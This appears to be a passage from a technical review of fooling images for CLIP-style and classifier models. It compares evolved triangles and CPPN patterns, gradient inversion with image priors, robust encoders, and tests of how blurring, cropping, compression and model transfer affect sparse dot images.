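The limit on opacity strongly affects the style. Where k triangles overlap at the maximum permitted opacity, 0.9ᵏ of the background still shows through, which is 35% for ten triangles. Hiding 90% of the background takes 22 overlapping triangles. Fifty triangles can't cover much of a canvas that thickly, so they tend to produce layers of soft colour whatever the label.

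Tian and Ha used 50 triangles and 2,000 steps to evolve pictures for single words, phrases and whole sentences. The labels "Self" and "Human" produced something like a human figure, and "Walt Disney Land" produced castle shapes. Four runs with the same label gave clearly different pictures. More triangles added detail up to a point, but the picture for "A picture of Tokyo" came out badly with 200. Tian and Ha suspect that so many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange.

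They compare the results to abstract expressionism and minimalist art. They note that other artists and researchers had connected CLIP to image generators and drawing programs with very different results. They suggest that the style comes from the "painter", the part of the system that turns numbers into an image. The classifier results are consistent with this.

The search method also matters. When Tian and Ha kept the same encoding but adjusted the 200 triangles with gradients instead of evolution, the abstractions were less clear and the boundaries between shapes more blurred. They had spent little time tuning the gradient version, so it may be capable of better results.

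### CPPNs and vision-language models

No published study seems to have evolved CPPNs against a CLIP score, so the direct comparison between static and CPPN patterns comes only from fixed-class classifiers. The closest method is Deep Daze. According to *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026), it generates images by updating the parameters of SIREN, a network that, like a CPPN, represents an image as a function of its coordinates. But Deep Daze uses CLIP's gradients, and SIREN's structure doesn't evolve as a CPPN's does.

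Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors. Unlike CLIP-style models, these models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, can answer in words about the images they are shown. In each session, an agent looked at 15 CPPN images at a time and chose which ones to breed. After 20 generations, it published one image and gave it a title. The instructions asked for images that resemble familiar objects, but nothing in the system maximised a numerical score.

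Earle and colleagues used SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model, only afterwards, to measure the results. For each of 1,824 object names, it found the best match among the published images. The collection made by people scored 0.089, as did one made by agents with 100 different personality prompts, while random choices scored 0.080. Despite the tie, the researchers found the human collection plainly more diverse and evocative.

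With 1,000 personality prompts, between 10% and 20% of the collection consisted of fine-grained patterns in which Earle and colleagues could see no object. They liken these patterns to adversarial attacks, and suggest that many agents may have shaped the same pattern in turn, making it suit several preferences. If so, it would resemble a master image. But some prompts described tastes that noise would suit, such as a fondness for bad analogue television reception, and an agent with that taste would be right to pick a noisy pattern. Earle and colleagues propose having a model caption each image several times to see whether it produces one description or many.

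These noisy images also show that a CPPN tends towards simple regular patterns but doesn't always produce them. A sine with a high enough frequency varies so quickly from pixel to pixel that the image can look close to static. For several of the smaller models that Earle and colleagues tried, the collections were full of such images.

### Fooling the model or depicting the label

The triangle pictures may not be fooling images. Tian and Ha say they match how people interpret the text, and if so, CLIP's high score is correct. But this was their own judgement, and they already knew the labels.

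The same doubt applies to some CPPN images. A chain-link fence, a quilt and a computer keyboard are largely repeated patterns, which a CPPN draws well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their images resemble the target class once the viewer knows its name. For such labels, a regular pattern may be a rough picture of the object.

Viewers could settle much of this if they saw the images before the labels. In the strictest test, they name what they see without a list of options. If many of them say "castle", the picture depicts a castle. This test is too strict for a label like "Self", which few people would offer as the name of any picture, even one it fits. Viewers can instead try to pick the right label from a list, which shows whether the image carries any information about the label that people can use.

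It is easy to overrate a good result when viewers choose a label from a list. Suppose 200 people each see a different image with ten possible labels, and 40 choose correctly. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Even so, four out of five viewers chose the wrong label. The result would suggest that viewers saw a trace of the label in some of the images, which is much less than recognising it.

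The result also depends on the wrong options viewers are given. Blue and orange might be enough to pick "starfish" over "baseball", but not over "goldfish". If viewers succeed only when the wrong options name things of different colours, the image conveys little beyond a colour scheme. The wrong options could also include labels for which the same method had evolved other pictures, so that viewers couldn't rule them out by style.

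Part of an image's score can also come from something people can't see, even when the image depicts its label. To test for this, artists without access to CLIP could depict the same labels with 50 triangles under the same limits. If viewers recognised both sets of pictures equally well but CLIP scored the evolved ones much higher, visible likeness could not explain the difference.

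## How image priors and robust encoders turn noise into recognisable pictures

A gradient search for an image that matches a given label can end in static or in a recognisable picture. One way to get a picture is to add an image prior, which is anything that makes the search favour images with the statistics of natural pictures. Another is to run the search on a robust encoder, whose embeddings move little under small worst-case changes to the pixels.

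### Searching for an image that survives random changes

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, looked for images that match a text, which they call inverting the model. Their search starts from random noise and maximises

average of s(A(x), c) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁

Here A is a random alteration of the image x. Each step scores a batch of differently altered copies of x against the label c, so an image gets a high score only if most of its copies match the label.

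The other two terms are penalties. TV, or total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 223 for a row of 224 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1), but only 1 for a row that brightens steadily from black to white. *Patch Rebirth* (2025), which uses the same term on image classifiers, reports that the penalty makes images markedly more natural and continuous. The last term is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and penalising it pulls those values towards zero.

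Each copy gets a random rotation of up to 30 degrees, a shift of up to 10% in each direction, scaling by a factor of 0.7 to 1.2, and a change of colour and contrast. About half the copies also get noise. The reasoning is that a picture of a bird still shows a bird after such changes, so an image that truly matches a label should still match it.

The image also grows during the search, which takes 3,400 steps with the Adam optimiser. It starts at 64 by 64 pixels and grows to 128 by 128 at step 900 and 224 by 224 at step 1,800. Most of the published pictures come from a ViT-B/16 model, which takes images 224 pixels wide, so each pixel of the starting image covers 3.5 pixels of the model's input in each direction. The early steps can therefore set only broad shapes and colours. In the last 1,600 steps, the search can change every pixel separately and could still add fine noise, but the penalties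 and the random alterations work against it.

### Why fine noise doesn't survive

Static raises the score because each pixel's change has the same sign as the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. Shifting the static by a few pixels breaks this match.

To see how much this matters, take a pattern of stripes that repeats every λ pixels. Suppose the derivatives form the same stripes and stay in place when the image moves. If the image shifts sideways by a random distance of up to D pixels either way, the average effect on the score is the original effect times

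sin(2πD/λ) / (2πD/λ)

A 10% shift of a 224-pixel image gives D = 22.4 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 200 pixels then keep 92% of their effect, and those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 70%. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep only 7%, and those that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 2%. Rotation adds to this loss, since turning the image by 30 degrees moves the middle of each edge by 58 pixels.

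The calculation assumes that the encoder responds to a pattern in only one place. Some fine detail works anywhere in the image, as fur texture presumably does for a dog label, and can survive. The random alterations select against patterns of any size that depend on exact positions.

SPOOK's dotted images depend heavily on the exact positions of their dots. Gupta and colleagues altered the finished images for 64 ImageNet labels and scored them again on OpenCLIP. Cropping to the central 90% and enlarging the result lowered the average score from 0.336 to 0.202, although it moved no point by more than about 11 pixels horizontally or vertically. The share of images whose label ranked first fell from 93.8% to 4.7%. A blank canvas scores about 0.176, so the crop removed roughly five-sixths of what the dots had gained, and a slight blur removed nearly three-quarters.

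Those images came from a search that scored only the unaltered image, so their failure doesn't mean that every fooling image would fail. A search that included cropping would reject these dots and might find others that withstand it. It would also maximise a different quantity, the average score over many altered views, which Croce and colleagues point out is not the score a CLIP-style model gives an image in use. A picture may therefore have a higher average than static but a lower ordinary score.

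### What the pictures revealed about the model

Kazemi and colleagues produced recognisable pictures of scenes that probably never appeared in a photograph, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals. The model can therefore guide a search towards combinations of concepts, but not always the right ones. For example, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. This fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a caption largely as a collection of words.

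The pictures also showed gender associations that the labels don't mention. Of 100 images for "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 as a man. It classified all 100 images of a nurse on a children's ward as a woman, but only one of 100 images of a firefighter at a fire. Because the second model may share the first one's associations, these figures don't establish what a person would see.

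Some harmless labels produced sexual images. With OpenAI's original CLIP model, a safety filter flagged three separate attempts at "A beautiful landscape" and 94 of 100 images for one actress's name. For the same name, it flagged 43 images from an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B and 53 from one trained on LAION-400M. Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's unpublished training data contained a lot of sexual material.

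The landscape case is also relevant to fooling images because it shows that a recognisable picture can still have an odd position in the embedding space. The 20 words whose embeddings lay closest to the label's were all innocuous, among them "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished image's embedding were mostly obscenities and insults. The search had raised the image's score for the label while also moving the image towards other texts. Kazemi and colleagues warn that what inversion reveals need not affect the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

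### Direct Ascent Synthesis

A later method gets pictures by changing how the search represents the image. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), the image is a sum of components at many resolutions:

x = U₁(P₁) + U₂(P₂) + … + U₂₂₄(P₂₂₄)

Each component Pᵣ is a small image of r by r pixels, and Uᵣ enlarges it to 224 by 224. The first is a single pixel that shifts the colour of the whole image, and the last has full resolution. The search still maximises the CLIP score, but it adjusts all the components at once instead of working through the resolutions in turn.

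The components contain about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image. Their sum can still be any image, including static, because the full-resolution component alone can represent any image. The method favours recognisable pictures over static only by changing which images the search reaches first.

The effect of a plain gradient step shows why. Each number in a small component controls a large block of pixels, so it collects the derivatives of all of them and then moves them all together. For patterns that a component of size r can represent, this multiplies the step by about (224/r)². A pattern with f cycles across the image needs a component at least 2f pixels wide, so the total multiplier is roughly

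Σ (224/r)² for r from 2f to 224, or about 224² / (2f) when f is small

That comes to about 14,000 for a pattern with two cycles, 6,500 for four, 3,000 for eight and 280 for fifty. A search on individual pixels multiplies every pattern by one. The broad patterns therefore grow much faster and can raise the score before fine noise builds up.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports generating detailed, recognisable images from text labels, as well as other uses such as transferring the style of one picture to another, all without further training. In an ablation, the results change from noise to pictures as the method's components are added. The paper concludes that discriminative models, which score or classify inputs, "inherently contain powerful generative capabilities" that earlier searches had failed to bring out.

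### Does the encoder or the prior supply the picture?

The images' power spectrum is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is about 1/f², meaning that a pattern's power falls with the square of its number of cycles, as in natural photographs. But the multiplier of about 1/f described above could produce this spectrum even if the encoder had learned nothing about photographs. If the encoder's derivatives were equally strong at every frequency, like white noise, the multiplier would still give an image a power spectrum of about 1/f², because power is the square of amplitude.

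Other work confirms that a prior can supply natural-looking structure without any knowledge of the subject. The *deep image prior* technique draws an image with an untrained convolutional network. According to *TITAN* (2022), the network's structure alone imposes reasonable image statistics, so adjusting its weights can remove noise from a photograph or fill in missing parts. *Readout Representation* (2025) uses such a network to reconstruct images from the internal features of image models.

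However, the prior can't determine what the picture shows, because neither a sum of enlarged images nor a penalty on rough pixels distinguishes a panda from a castle. If the same prior yields a panda for one label and a castle for another, the difference must come from the encoders.

Kazemi and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the encoder matters. They inverted three CLIP models, each with a ResNet-50 image encoder but trained on a different dataset. The model trained on 400 million image-text pairs gave much better pictures than those trained on 12 and 15 million pairs. The datasets differ in more than size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but if the prior alone had produced the pictures, they would have been equally good for all three models.

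The claim of hidden generative ability is therefore partly right. The encoder contains information about what things look like, and the search can extract it. But a generative model must also favour pictures over static, and the CLIP score doesn't do that on its own, since the search returns to noise without the added prior. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* reports no standard measure of image quality and has no control with an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the natural look comes from the prior alone. Asking people to name the pictures without knowing the labels would test whether the search extracts recognisable content from the encoder.

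*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim, but its method relies on even more added structure. It draws the image with a network that computes colours from coordinates, as a CPPN does, and the search adjusts the network's weights rather than the pixels. Successive layers handle different frequencies, so the image develops from coarse to fine.

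D'Orazio and colleagues describe their method as making images with CLIP alone, meaning that they use no pretrained image generator and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. But they start the search from a robust initial state, bring the text embeddings closer to the image embeddings, and add a loss that pushes the result towards the statistics of natural images. Better pictures from this method therefore don't by themselves show that CLIP contains more than earlier searches suggested.

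### Changing the encoder instead

Croce and colleagues got recognisable results without a prior of this kind by training the encoder differently. They started from finished OpenCLIP models and used adversarial training, which exposes a model to the worst small changes that an attack can find. One of their two versions, called FARE, minimises

max over δ of ‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖²

where g₀ is the original encoder, g is the one in training, and δ may change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. Each training step has two parts. An inner gradient search looks for the δ that moves the embedding of a photograph furthest from its original position. An update to the weights then reduces that distance. After two passes through ImageNet, the encoder gives altered photographs nearly the embeddings that the original encoder gave the unaltered ones. The old text encoder therefore still works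 with it. The other version, TeCoA, uses ImageNet's labels and trains the model to classify altered photographs correctly.

Croce and colleagues then ran the search described earlier, which they call text inversion. It starts from a noisy grey image and changes it to match a text. They ran 500 steps of a variant of projected gradient descent, using a convolutional encoder called ConvNeXt. The ordinary version of the encoder produced mainly noise, while both robust versions produced clearly recognisable features of the label, including those of famous paintings and public figures.

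The vector of changes to the colour values could have a length of at most 100, which is a loose limit. Spread evenly, it allows every value to change by 66 levels, and turning every value fully black or white would give a length of only 194. The two encoders had the same starting point, limit and number of steps, so the difference in the results must come from the encoder.

In a second experiment, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs from their embeddings and used different models to compare each result with its original. The reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals when measured with that same model, but only 0.34 with the FARE model and 0.07 with DINO, an image encoder trained without text. Reconstructions from the FARE model were visibly better and reached 0.43 with DINO. Measured with ordinary CLIP, they scored only 0.70,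 compared with 0.99 for the noise.

### Why a robust encoder brings out visible features

A change too small to notice can have a huge effect on an ordinary encoder, as in the attacks on ImageBind that altered each pixel by at most one grey level.

Suppose instead that no change of up to 4 levels could move the score by more than 0.03 (an illustrative figure). Raising the score by 0.2 would then take at least seven such changes in succession. Faint static would no longer be enough, because some values would have to move by more than 24 levels in total.

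This explains why the changes must be large, but not why they look like what the label describes. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that a small change can switch on or off, so the encoder relies on sturdier ones such as overall shape. These are more likely to be the features that people use too.

Their measurements of visual similarity support the idea. The test compared people's and models' choices of which of two images was more like a reference image. The ordinary ConvNeXt encoder's choices matched people's in 87.2% of cases, the FARE version's in 90.6% and the TeCoA version's in 92.3%. The encoders were not trained on these judgements.

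Robust training has a similar effect on text encoders. In examples from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), captions reconstructed from a robust encoder's embeddings were missing fewer words than those reconstructed from an ordinary encoder's.

Priors and robust encoders also work together. Croce and colleagues repeated text inversion with 32 randomly altered views of the image at every step. This procedure came from *CLIPAG* (2024), which trained a CLIP model to have more meaningful gradients. Even ordinary CLIP now gave interpretable images, but the robust encoders still gave better ones, with much less fine noise.

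| Search | Starting point | Added constraint | Image encoder | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inversion, Croce and colleagues | Grey with faint noise | Loose limit on total change | Ordinary ConvNeXt | Mainly noise |
| The same | Grey with faint noise | Loose limit on total change | Robust ConvNeXt | Recognisable features of the label |
| Text inversion with 32 views, Croce and colleagues | Grey with faint noise | Random shifts, colours and cut-outs | Ordinary ConvNeXt | Interpretable, with more fine noise |
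| The same | Grey with faint noise | Random shifts, colours and cut-outs | Robust ConvNeXt | Clearer, with much less fine noise |
| CLIP inversion, Kazemi and colleagues | Random noise | Random alterations, two penalties, rising resolution | Ordinary, mostly ViT-B/16 | Recognisable pictures |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis* | No existing picture needed | Sum of components from 1 to 224 pixels wide | Ordinary CLIP | Detailed, recognisable pictures |
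| Implicit inversion, D'Orazio and colleagues | Network with a robust initial state | Coarse-to-fine network, loss based on natural images | Ordinary CLIP | Recognisable pictures |

The fairest comparison is within each pair in the first four rows, where only the encoder changes. The 32-view runs also used a different optimiser and twice as many steps as the one-view runs.

### Do robust encoders resist fooling images without a limit?

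No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to answer this directly. Most tests of robust CLIP models allow only small changes to real photographs. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports results for a limit of one level out of 255. Croce and colleagues mostly used a limit of four, and raised it to eight in their attack on the safety filter.

Text inversion comes closest because its limit is so loose. It shows that gradient search from a grey image tends to produce visible features on a robust encoder. But Croce and colleagues wanted to see what the encoder had learned, so they didn't compare the scores with those of real photographs or ask people whether they recognised the label. An image with some features of a spaniel could still outscore photographs of spaniels for reasons that aren't visible in it.

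Adversarial training also gives no guarantee for a white canvas or a page of dots, because it controls only the embeddings of images close to its training data, the ImageNet photographs. SPOOK's changes are also of a different kind, because they alter very few colour values by large amounts. If the roughly 437 accepted values for an ImageNet label are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total change has a length of about 12, while Croce and colleagues measured robustness to changes of length 3.

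Gupta and colleagues did not try SPOOK on robust encoders. A simple first test would be to run it on an ordinary OpenCLIP model and its FARE version, starting from the same white canvas and using the same number of queries. If SPOOK failed, a gradient search that could change every pixel would still be necessary, because SPOOK is a black-box search and might have got stuck. If either search succeeded, people who didn't know the labels would have to look at the images, because an image that scores highly on a robust encoder might visibly resemble its label.

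Even a good result would have drawbacks. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary zero-shot classification. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* argues that such training makes the image encoder less expressive, and advises against relying on it as the only protection. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural variations in classification, segmentation and answering questions about images, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

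## Which parts and properties of a fooling image earn the score

Nobody can tell why an encoder scores static or scattered dots so high just by looking at them, so researchers have altered finished fooling images and scored them again. If a change lowers the score, it has probably damaged something the score depended on. But an alteration can also add something new. Blurring a patch, for example, removes the detail and leaves a smooth square.

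### Blurring one region at a time

An occlusion map shows how the score changes as a hidden patch moves across the image. Freiberger and colleagues made such maps for their master images of ten painting titles. They moved a 75 by 75 pixel square across each 336 by 336 pixel image in steps of two pixels, heavily blurred the area inside it, and recorded the score for each title at each position.

Blurring any part of a master image lowered its score by 0.1 to 0.2. Blurring part of a real painting changed its score less, and the score could rise or fall depending on the location. The maps of these changes for a master image differed somewhat from title to title, but no region affected the score for only one title. This rules out a collage, with a hidden trace of *Guernica* in one corner and of *The Kiss* in another.

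The drop in score from blurring one square is surprisingly large, given that the square covers only 5% of the image. Random noise scores about 0.14 with the titles and the image from gradient search scores 0.54, so the optimised pattern adds about 0.40. If every region contributed independently and in proportion to its area, blurring the square would lower the score by about 0.02, but the measured drop is five to ten times that. Either the regions depend on one another, or the smooth square itself lowers the score.

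Freiberger and colleagues also scored the blurred images with "Random noise image", a label the searches had not targeted, which helps to separate these possibilities. That score changed much less, and for the altered picture it rose when they blurred large areas. So a smooth square doesn't lower the match with every text equally. Filling the square with fresh random static would be a better control, at least for the static image, because it would destroy the optimised pattern without adding a visible object.

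The image from latent variable evolution withstood blurring better than the other two. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to its grainier, higher-contrast pattern.

### Removing repeated elements

Many of the CPPN images that fooled AlexNet repeat one element, like the buttons on the "remote control". CPPNs tend to produce repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether it also raised the score. They removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. Its confidence fell slightly for many of the images.

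They concluded that such networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a fox should be less confident about an image with many pairs of fox ears. Earlier work with gradient searches had produced such images.

The small drop is hard to interpret because the softmax compresses differences near 100%. At a confidence of 99.99%, the odds in favour of the label are about 10,000 to 1. If removing half the copies cut those odds tenfold, the confidence would still be 99.9%. The extra copies may therefore have a larger effect on the odds than one would guess from the small drop in confidence.

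The test also changed only the number of elements, so it doesn't show whether their arrangement matters. Scattering the same buttons at random instead of in a grid would test that directly. And AlexNet is a convolutional classifier, so a CLIP-style model may respond to repetition differently.

### Compression, cropping and blur

Gupta and colleagues tested SPOOK images with cropping, blurring, JPEG compression and resizing, on both OpenCLIP and DINOv3. The crop and blur undid most of the dots' gains on OpenCLIP.

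| Change | OpenCLIP score | OpenCLIP ASR@1 | OpenCLIP median rank | DINOv3 score | DINOv3 ASR@1 | DINOv3 median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 93.8% | 1 | 0.527 | 82.8% | 1 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.230 | 14.1% | 23 | −0.032 | 0% | 238 |
| Central 90%, enlarged | 0.202 | 4.7% | 119 | 0.014 | 4.7% | 159 |
| Central 80%, enlarged | 0.192 | 4.7% | 162 | 0.003 | 1.6% | 216 |
| Slight blur | 0.219 | 18.8% | 21 | 0.071 | 15.6% | 67 |
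| Shrunk to half width and restored | 0.215 | 14.1% | 21 | 0.053 | 9.4% | 79 |

(Both models had ImageNet targets. With only 64 images, 14.1% is nine images and 4.7% is three.)

JPEG compression lowers a fooling image's score a lot, even though it doesn't shift any part of the image. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A single dot adds a little to nearly every pattern in its block, so rounding can smear the dot or erase much of it. The score therefore depends on the exact colours of individual pixels.

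Cropping the image and enlarging what remains removes some dots, and moves and softens the rest. Keeping the central 90% of the width and height removes 19% of the area, and presumably about 19% of the dots. If every dot contributed equally, this loss would lower the OpenCLIP score by about 0.03, but the score fell by 0.133, so most of the drop must come from the enlargement. A slight blur alone lowered the score by 0.117, so softening may matter as much as position. Shifting the whole image by a few pixels, without resizing it, would isolate the effect of position.

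Some of the signal survives compression and cropping, but usually too little to rank the target label first. If the images were unrelated to their targets, the median rank would be about 500. On OpenCLIP, it was 23 after JPEG compression and 162 after the harsher crop. On DINOv3, compression brought the average score back down to that of a blank canvas, but the median rank was still 238.

The test didn't include photographs of the same targets, so it doesn't measure how much more fragile the dots are than ordinary pictures. Freiberger and colleagues note that CLIP is robust to blur and occlusion in natural images, and attribute this to its varied training data. Removing colour lowers the scores of Chen and colleagues' optimised pictures far more than those of the originals.

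### Blending with a photograph

A SPOOK image might be an extremely faint or incomplete version of a real picture, at least as far as the encoder is concerned. To test this, Gupta and colleagues mixed each SPOOK image with a real photograph of its target, pixel by pixel:

x(t) = (1 − t) · dots + t · photograph

The mixture is the SPOOK image at t = 0 and the photograph at t = 1. On both OpenCLIP and DINOv3, the score often dropped sharply as the photograph began to appear and recovered only as it became dominant. Some mixtures scored lower than either image alone.

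A linear encoder could not produce this dip. It would map a mixture of the two images to the same mixture of their embeddings. The dot product of that mixed embedding with the label's embedding would be the same mixture of the two images' dot products, and its length would be at most the same mixture of their lengths. The score is the dot product divided by the length, so if both images score above zero, the mixture could not score below the lower of the two. The dip therefore shows that the encoder is strongly nonlinear between the two images.

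Gupta and colleagues infer that dots score highly through sparse off-manifold features, while photographs do so through natural visual content. If SPOOK images were just degraded photographs, they argue, one might expect the score to stay high along the way.

The dip is consistent with that, but a simpler explanation may be that the photograph masks the dots. A mixture with t = 0.3 is a pale photograph covered with weakened dots, and SPOOK hardly worked on a canvas of random noise, apparently because a varied background masks the dots. Two photographs of different spaniels might also score worse when mixed, because the result is a double exposure. Gupta and colleagues did not test such pairs.

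They also measured a third path, from the blank canvas to the photograph. At the same value of t, the mixture on that path contains the same pale photograph without the dots, so subtracting its score from the score of the mixture with dots gives what the dots still contribute. If the result is negative, the dots now lower the score, and masking alone can't explain the dip.

### Testing the image on another model

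Testing the same image on other models shows whether its score depends on something those models also respond to. The table compares SPOOK images with the CPPN patterns of Nguyen and colleagues.

| Images | Made on | Tested on | Intended or same label first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% | 176 |
| Dots | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.4% | 321 |
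| Dots | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 0.6% | 386 |
| Dots | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 449 |
| Patterns | AlexNet | AlexNet with other starting weights | 63% to 66% | not reported |
| Patterns | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |
| Patterns | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |

Gupta and colleagues call their images model-specific triggers, which is fair because the target rarely comes first on another model. Dots made on ViT-B/16 still transfer weakly to ViT-B/32, where the target label's median rank of 176 is better than chance.

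The patterns transferred much more often, but usually with lower confidence. Only 5% to 7% of the patterns received the same label with at least 99% confidence from both versions of AlexNet. Nearly all the patterns with matching labels scored higher on the network for which they had evolved. The patterns thus contained features that both networks responded to, but evolution had also adapted them to one network.

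Nguyen and colleagues also evolved patterns against three classifiers at once, scoring each pattern by the classifiers' average confidence. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, they obtained images with an average of at least 90%. Each classifier must have given such an image at least 70%, so these images fooled all three. The median over all classes, 65.2%, is weaker evidence that an image fooled all three, since two classifiers near 98% and one near zero would be enough to reach it.

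### Patterns and dots

It is tempting to conclude that patterns carry features many models share, while dots exploit the peculiarities of one model. The two studies can't establish this because they differ in almost everything else:

- The patterns fooled classifiers trained on the same ImageNet photographs with the same 1,000 classes, which gives the classifiers good reason to learn similar features. The dots fooled encoders with other designs and training methods.
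- The search for patterns averaged over several crops, which favours features that don't depend on exact positions. SPOOK scored only the exact image.
- The patterns changed the whole canvas, and the dots well under 1% of its colour values.

Earlier results with gradients also don't fit a simple division. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used one vision transformer to make faint changes to images, and these changes always fooled a closely related model. Fine noise can therefore transfer very well if the models are similar enough.

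The images needed for a fair comparison of encodings already exist. In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues made patterns, static and dots for 1,000 classes on each of three classifiers, but they did not report how the images made for one classifier scored on the other two. One run of each method would give 9,000 images, and testing each image on the other two classifiers would take 18,000 queries, fewer than SPOOK uses for one label. Comparing these scores among images with similar confidence on their original classifier would show how much the encoding matters.

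### Traces of the label

The most intuitive explanation is that some fooling images contain a few features of what the label names. Besides the starfish colours and baseball stitching, the CPPN patterns for digits on LeNet make this plausible. Across runs, patterns for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and patterns for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Patterns for 9, 6 and 2 were the most likely to fool a second network, and separate runs had produced similar designs for each of these digits.

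People can also sometimes guess what label a network will give an adversarial image. The 2020 paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance for most of the images tested. Guessing a computer's answer from a list is much easier than recognising an object, so this is evidence only that the images contain some visible trace of the label.

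Such traces would explain why patterns transfer between classifiers and why extra copies of an element help, but they explain the dots poorly. Even the overall tint of a SPOOK image is too faint to indicate its label. If 437 edits each lower a value by half its range, the image darkens on average by 0.15%, or less than half a grey level.

Tests on real art confirm that CLIP responds to visible content. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, paired 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with short descriptions. The best model ranked the right description first for 83% of them. When the options were only the names of artistic styles, the best model chose correctly for 46%, often confusing related styles such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. So if a fooling image looks like abstract art, its score for an object label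 more likely comes from shapes and colours linked to the object than from the style.

### Predictive features that people don't use

A fooling image could also contain real evidence for its label in a form that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes this for adversarial examples, which it attributes to non-robust features, patterns in the training data that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

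For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is a number computed from an image x and centred so that it averages zero. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over real images is positive, because the feature's sign then tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if making the worst small change to each image brings that average to zero or below.

The main evidence comes from an experiment that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) summarises. Researchers slightly altered photographs until a network misclassified them, for example classifying a dog as a cat, and labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. It performed well above chance, even though the visible content of its training pictures did not match their labels. The faint alterations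 to the dog photographs must therefore have contained something that real cats also have.

This account also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same predictive patterns. It is compatible with the damage from JPEG compression, cropping and blur, because the patterns are brittle by definition. It also fits the visible features that gradient searches produce on robust encoders.

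The account may not fully apply to CLIP-style models. Ilyas and colleagues studied small changes to natural pictures, not dots on a blank page. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also cites findings that non-robust features are less effective in methods that learn without labels, including contrastive learning. CLIP's training is contrastive, but its captions provide a kind of label, so it isn't clear whether those findings apply to it.

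*Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features also mislead ordinary classifiers on unaltered photographs, and identifies a set of test images on which robust models outperform standard ones. If they do, such features affect everyday predictions as well as predictions under attack.

### Scores that training never constrained

The remaining explanation is that high scores far from the training data are a by-product of training, because the loss never limited them. This explanation doesn't require the image to contain hidden evidence. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls images "adversarial bugs" if they exploit such blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

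Nguyen and colleagues favoured a version of this for classifiers. A classifier divides the space of all images into regions, one per class, and real examples can occupy only a small part of a region. An image deep inside the "lion" region gets high confidence no matter how little it resembles a lion. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could discount that confidence, but a plain classifier doesn't estimate this.

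The CLIP score has no such estimate either. A score of 0.33 accounts for only 0.33², or 11%, of the squared length of the image embedding. The other 89% can point in any direction at right angles to the label's embedding, including directions that indicate static. In Freiberger and colleagues' figures, real paintings scored 0.12 to 0.18 with the label "Random noise image", a picture of random noise scored 0.28, and the three master images scored 0.22 to 0.27. The master images' embeddings therefore reflect their resemblance to noise, but this resemblance does not lower their scores with "Mona Lisa".

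AI-generated paintings are a milder example. Asperti and colleagues used 953 that people had rated for how well they followed their prompts and for defects such as extra fingers. A linear regression on the CLIP embedding explained almost none of the variation in the defect ratings. The CLIP score had a correlation of about 0.4 with people's prompt ratings, compared with about 0.7 between one person's ratings and another's. Adding the human defect ratings to the score raised its correlation to nearly 0.5, so the score had left out something that people cared about. These results suggest that visible flaws lower a CLIP score only slightly, even in pictures far closer to real paintings than static is.

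For SPOOK images, I would put more weight on unconstrained scores than on either of the other explanations.

The dots transfer poorly even between two OpenCLIP models, and the dip in the blending test doesn't suggest that they add to the evidence in a photograph. But they rank too well on ViT-B/32 for their effect to come only from blind spots unique to one set of weights. Models with similar designs may share blind spots, or the dots may contain a small amount of real evidence.

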